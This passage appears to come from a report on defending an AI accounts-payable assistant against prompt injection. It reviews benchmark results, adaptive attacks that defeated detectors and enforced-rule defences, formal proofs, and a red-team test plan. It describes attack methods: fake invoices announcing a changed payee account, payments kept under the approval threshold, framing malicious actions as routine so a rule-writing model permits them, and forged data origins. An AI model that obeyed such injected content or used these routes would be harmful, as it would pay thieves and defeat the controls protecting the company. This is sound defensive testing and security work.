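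| Supplier works out the approval threshold | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delay reveals the threshold | Pay everything in one weekly run |
| Add-on has a hostile description or code | Limit payments and mail, not the add-on's own connections | Planner trusts the description | May treat it as trusted | May never see it | Review updates, block its network access |
| Thief's account is already in the register | Allow it | No effect | Treat the account as trusted | Asked once, but may approve | Independent confirmation, a second approver, a delay |

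## Testing the design against attackers who know it

The company needs evidence that the rules, plans and labels resist attacks when used together before it lets the assistant pay anyone. Most published evidence comes from running an agent against a fixed set of attacks and counting how many succeed.

### What no successes in 629 cases means

In *SecureClaw*'s rerun of CaMeL, none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded. If the cases were independent and each attack had the same probability *p* of success, the probability that none would succeed is (1 − *p*)^629, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.48%. Under these assumptions, the success rate for attacks like these is at most about 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

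The cases aren't independent, because AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The three settings that *AutoDojo* used have 389 cases but only 21 attacker's goals. If a defence always stopped or always missed a given goal, whatever the user had asked for, the 389 cases would provide only as much evidence as 21 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out only attack success rates above 13%.

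Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts. A payment rule with a single gap may stop every email in the test, but an attacker who finds the gap can use it every time.

Attackers can beat a defence that passed a fixed test by adapting their attacks very little. In *AutoDojo*, a language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds, with only its success rate as feedback. The detector PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. One fixed attack was a bill containing a message that ordered the "AI assistant" to send money. The revised version was an ordinary-looking bill for a fee of 0.01, with a notice that the payee's account had changed, and PIGuard detected no instruction in it.

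Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also tested their own defence, a model that rewrites each tool result to leave out suspicious instructions. At first, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. When they moved on to more deceptive templates and then to attacks adapted to the defence, 30% succeeded on the chat tasks.

They also found mistakes in how benchmarks score agents. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. After they corrected such mistakes, an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents hadn't selected them. Providing these tools only when agents selected them reduced the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3%.

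Comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks can mislead too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 from a vulnerable subset, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

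A low attack success rate may also be due to the model alone. In *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. A vendor could add a useless control to that agent and still report a rate near zero.

### Adaptive attacks on enforced rules

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were prompts, trained models and detectors. An attacker facing rules enforced in code must instead find a harmful action that the rules allow, or get the rules changed. Narisetty and colleagues tried to get the rules changed in Progent, which uses a model to write and update them.

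The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, pairing each task with every attacker goal. They left out the travel tasks because the model kept getting stuck in long loops. For the adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the results.

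| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility with Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office setting, it halved the number of tasks the agent completed, although no attack had succeeded there even without Progent. The office setting's zero attack success rate also makes the averages look better. Excluding the office tasks, Progent reduced attack success from 39% to 6%.

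Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about this result. The model was weak, and they tried only one template for the adaptive attack. Presenting the action as routine may also have weakened the attack by making the order less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. They didn't try gradient attacks, or attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same 24 user tasks, so the agreement shows only that the test is repeatable. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools for agents on the same principle.

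*AutoDojo* tested Progent more broadly, with five models. The revised attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time, and did better than the fixed attacks on three of the models. Against DRIFT, they succeeded at least twice as often as the fixed attacks on all five models, reaching 9.0% on one. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether a change of plan is acceptable, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgment. The highest success rate against CaMeL was 1.8%, and all the successful attacks were in the travel tasks.

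These results are encouraging for enforced rules. However, the attacker in *AutoDojo* never learned which defence it faced and had only six rounds to improve each injection, so a thief who has read the company's payment rules could do better.

### How much legitimate work the defences block

*AgentDyn*, whose open-ended tasks CaMeL failed on, also shows how much work other defences block. The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub, and everyday jobs such as paying bills. They average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo.

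The researchers tried ten defences. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.9% |
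| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool filter (picks the tools at the start) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the defences with low attack success achieved it by preventing the agent from doing much at all. The tool filter removed tools that the agent later needed. Progent's rule-writing model made mistakes when there were many tools, and the mistakes built up over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. With other models, the agent completed between 3% and 25% of the tasks under Progent.

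PromptGuard 2 did well without an attack, but its completion rate fell to 20.8% under attack. It discards a tool's entire output if it finds an injection anywhere in it. In the accounts assistant, `read_mail` returns several messages at once, so a stranger could block Harlow Paper's bill by sending an obvious injection on the same day.

*AgentDyn* counts some questionable tasks as legitimate. In one scenario, a friend emails a username and password and asks the agent to buy a light bulb through the friend's account. Many companies would want their agent to check with someone first. The attacks are also weak against newer models, as the researchers acknowledge. Even attacks they designed for particular scenarios succeeded only 3.0% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5.

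A defence called ROPE reduced task completion much less. It traces sensitive arguments to their source and blocks a call if any comes from untrusted content. When *AutoDojo* ran it on the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%, while the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 51.1% to 2.1%. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE cut the completion rate from 36.7% to 25.0%. Four of ROPE's five designers also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

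### What a formal proof adds

A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, not just the sample that a test tries. Proving that an agent is secure first requires a definition of security. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data. The accounts assistant violates this whenever it tells Harlow Paper that an invoice has been paid.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks the difference between two sets of private data, *s*₁ and *s*₂, if an outsider who sends the same emails in both cases sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every *s*₁ and *s*₂,

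the real agent leaks the difference ⇒ the reference agent leaks it too.

The reference may need different emails to do this. If Harlow Paper can learn an invoice's status by asking, an injection that extracts it reveals nothing extra. But if an injection extracts next year's paper budget, which the plan never sends to anyone, the agent is insecure.

This definition can accept an agent that reveals more than its plan allows. Suppose the plan lets a supplier guess the budget and learn whether the guess is right. For any two budgets, some guess tells them apart, so the agent would still count as secure if an injection made it reveal the whole budget. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, which rejects this agent by requiring the reference's emails to be chosen without knowing the secret.

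A fence is code that permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The main theorem is that every plan with a fence is relatively secure, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call, that the model obeys injections at times fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines.

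A fence would stop the accounts assistant from paying anyone after it had opened an invoice. A monitor that refuses every call is also relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. A proof of relative security therefore needs to come with a test of how much useful work the agent can still do.

Dongol also analyses 25 small example agents, which show that the order of events matters. Blocking outgoing mail after the agent has read an email is too late, because the injected message may already have been sent. A limit of one message per run can also fail, because the injected message may be sent before the planned one and use up the limit. If a person approves the mail tool in general, an injected message can be sent under that approval. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an outsider who can time the replies may still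 learn something. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example.

The proofs cover leaks but not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as the theft of £9,600. They also leave out hostile tool descriptions, mistakes by the planner, groups of agents, and agents whose model chooses every call. They rely on seven assumptions about the system, any of which could fail in practice.

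| Assumption | How it could fail in the accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Trusted code runs the plan | The model can skip a step |
| Every tool call and read goes through the monitor | The assistant can also reach the mail server from a command line |
| The model sees untrusted text only after the monitor allows the read | The program puts email previews in the prompt |
| Outsiders can't see refusals | The supplier receives an error message |
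| Outsiders can't see the agent's internal steps | A summary on the clerk's screen loads an outside image |
| A new session clears everything the model remembers from untrusted text | The assistant reloads notes it made from Monday's email |
| Outsiders can't write to trusted sources | A supplier chooses its own name in the register |

A company can test each of these directly, which is often easier than finding an injection that works.

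### A test plan for the accounts assistant

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules, forges the origin of data, tries to deceive the people who approve actions, and looks for leaks through the agent's behaviour. The company can run it on a copy of the assistant connected to a simulated bank and mail server.

The testers should first assume that the attacker fully controls the models. They replace the quarantined model with a script and choose its answers themselves, then do the same with the planner. The test then doesn't depend on whether a model happens to obey a particular email. If the script can pay an unlisted account, the controls are faulty, however well the real model behaves. The results also remain valid when the company switches to a new model, provided the rules and tools stay the same.

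Next, the testers should cause as much harm as they can without triggering a refusal or a request to the clerk. Suppose 30 suppliers each have £2,000 left on their orders. The testers could use false bills to make the agent pay out £60,000, all to registered accounts and in payments below the £5,000 approval threshold. The company could probably recover most of this from honest suppliers, but it may still want a daily limit. The testers should repeat the exercise as a dishonest supplier and as a thief whose account is already in the register.

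Testers can attack the labels by planting a different made-up account number in every place an outsider can write, including attachments, supplier names and forwarded messages. They then run the assistant for several days, with saved notes and summarised conversations, and search the tool calls for those numbers. If a number turns up with a trusted label and no recorded endorsement, they can trace it to the source the system labelled wrongly. They should also add a tool without a label and check that the system doesn't trust its output.

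Testing the approver requires the people who will do the job. The company can tell staff that tests will happen, then add one false request a week to the clerk's usual 17, set up so that approving it moves no money. If the clerk catches all 52 in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.6%, at 95% confidence. The tests may also make the clerk more alert than usual. On a separate day, the testers should flood the queue to see whether the limits on requests hold and genuine bills still get paid.

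After that, the testers put the real models back and attack the whole system by email, with full knowledge of its design and as many attempts as their time allows. They should record the number of attempts along with the successes.

The company needs to measure three things in the same runs, with the same settings.

| Measure | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost and records disclosed, on average and in the worst case | A single unprotected task that the average hides |
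| Utility | Share of last month's real requests that the assistant completes correctly | An assistant that is safe because it does very little |
| Requests for approval | Number per week, and share of false requests approved | Controls that leave the hard decisions to a tired clerk |

If the measures come from separate runs, a vendor can report the attack success rate from a strict setting and the completion rate from a loose one.

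The number of cases limits what a perfect score can show. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks of a given kind succeed, testers need about 300 independent cases in which the attack fails, with no successes. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. For a rule in ordinary code, reading the code and testing values around each limit, such as £5,000.00 and £5,000.01, is usually more useful than running many attacks.

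### What a buyer should ask to see

A vendor's claim to use a well-known design is not enough. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands, and tested each with five models. Neither adaptation reduced attacks by an amount distinguishable from no defence. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own versions, but a vendor's product is also an adaptation. The buyer should ask for evidence about the version on sale:

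- the written rules, every point where the system starts to trust outside data, and the check it makes there
- the results of tests in which the attacker chose the models' outputs
- what the testers knew, how many attempts they made, and whether they could adjust their attacks
- the same model's results without the controls, on the same cases
- every successful attack that the vendor excluded from the score, with the reason
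- the number of requests a person had to approve, and who played that person in the test
- for any proof, the exact property it covers and evidence that the product meets each assumption.

The list of excluded attacks matters because a buyer may not accept the researchers' reason for excluding an attack, such as the one on FIDES that changed only some text.

The buyer should also run a trial with its own work, since the vendor's test tasks may be easier to plan or need fewer approvals. For example, the buyer could give the assistant a month of old invoices, with a few false ones added, and count how many it pays correctly and how many it returns to the clerk. The vendor should rerun the scripted attacks whenever it changes a tool or a rule, and repeat the email attacks when it changes the model. If the vendor updates the product automatically, the contract should specify who does this testing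 and whether the buyer can refuse an update until the results arrive.
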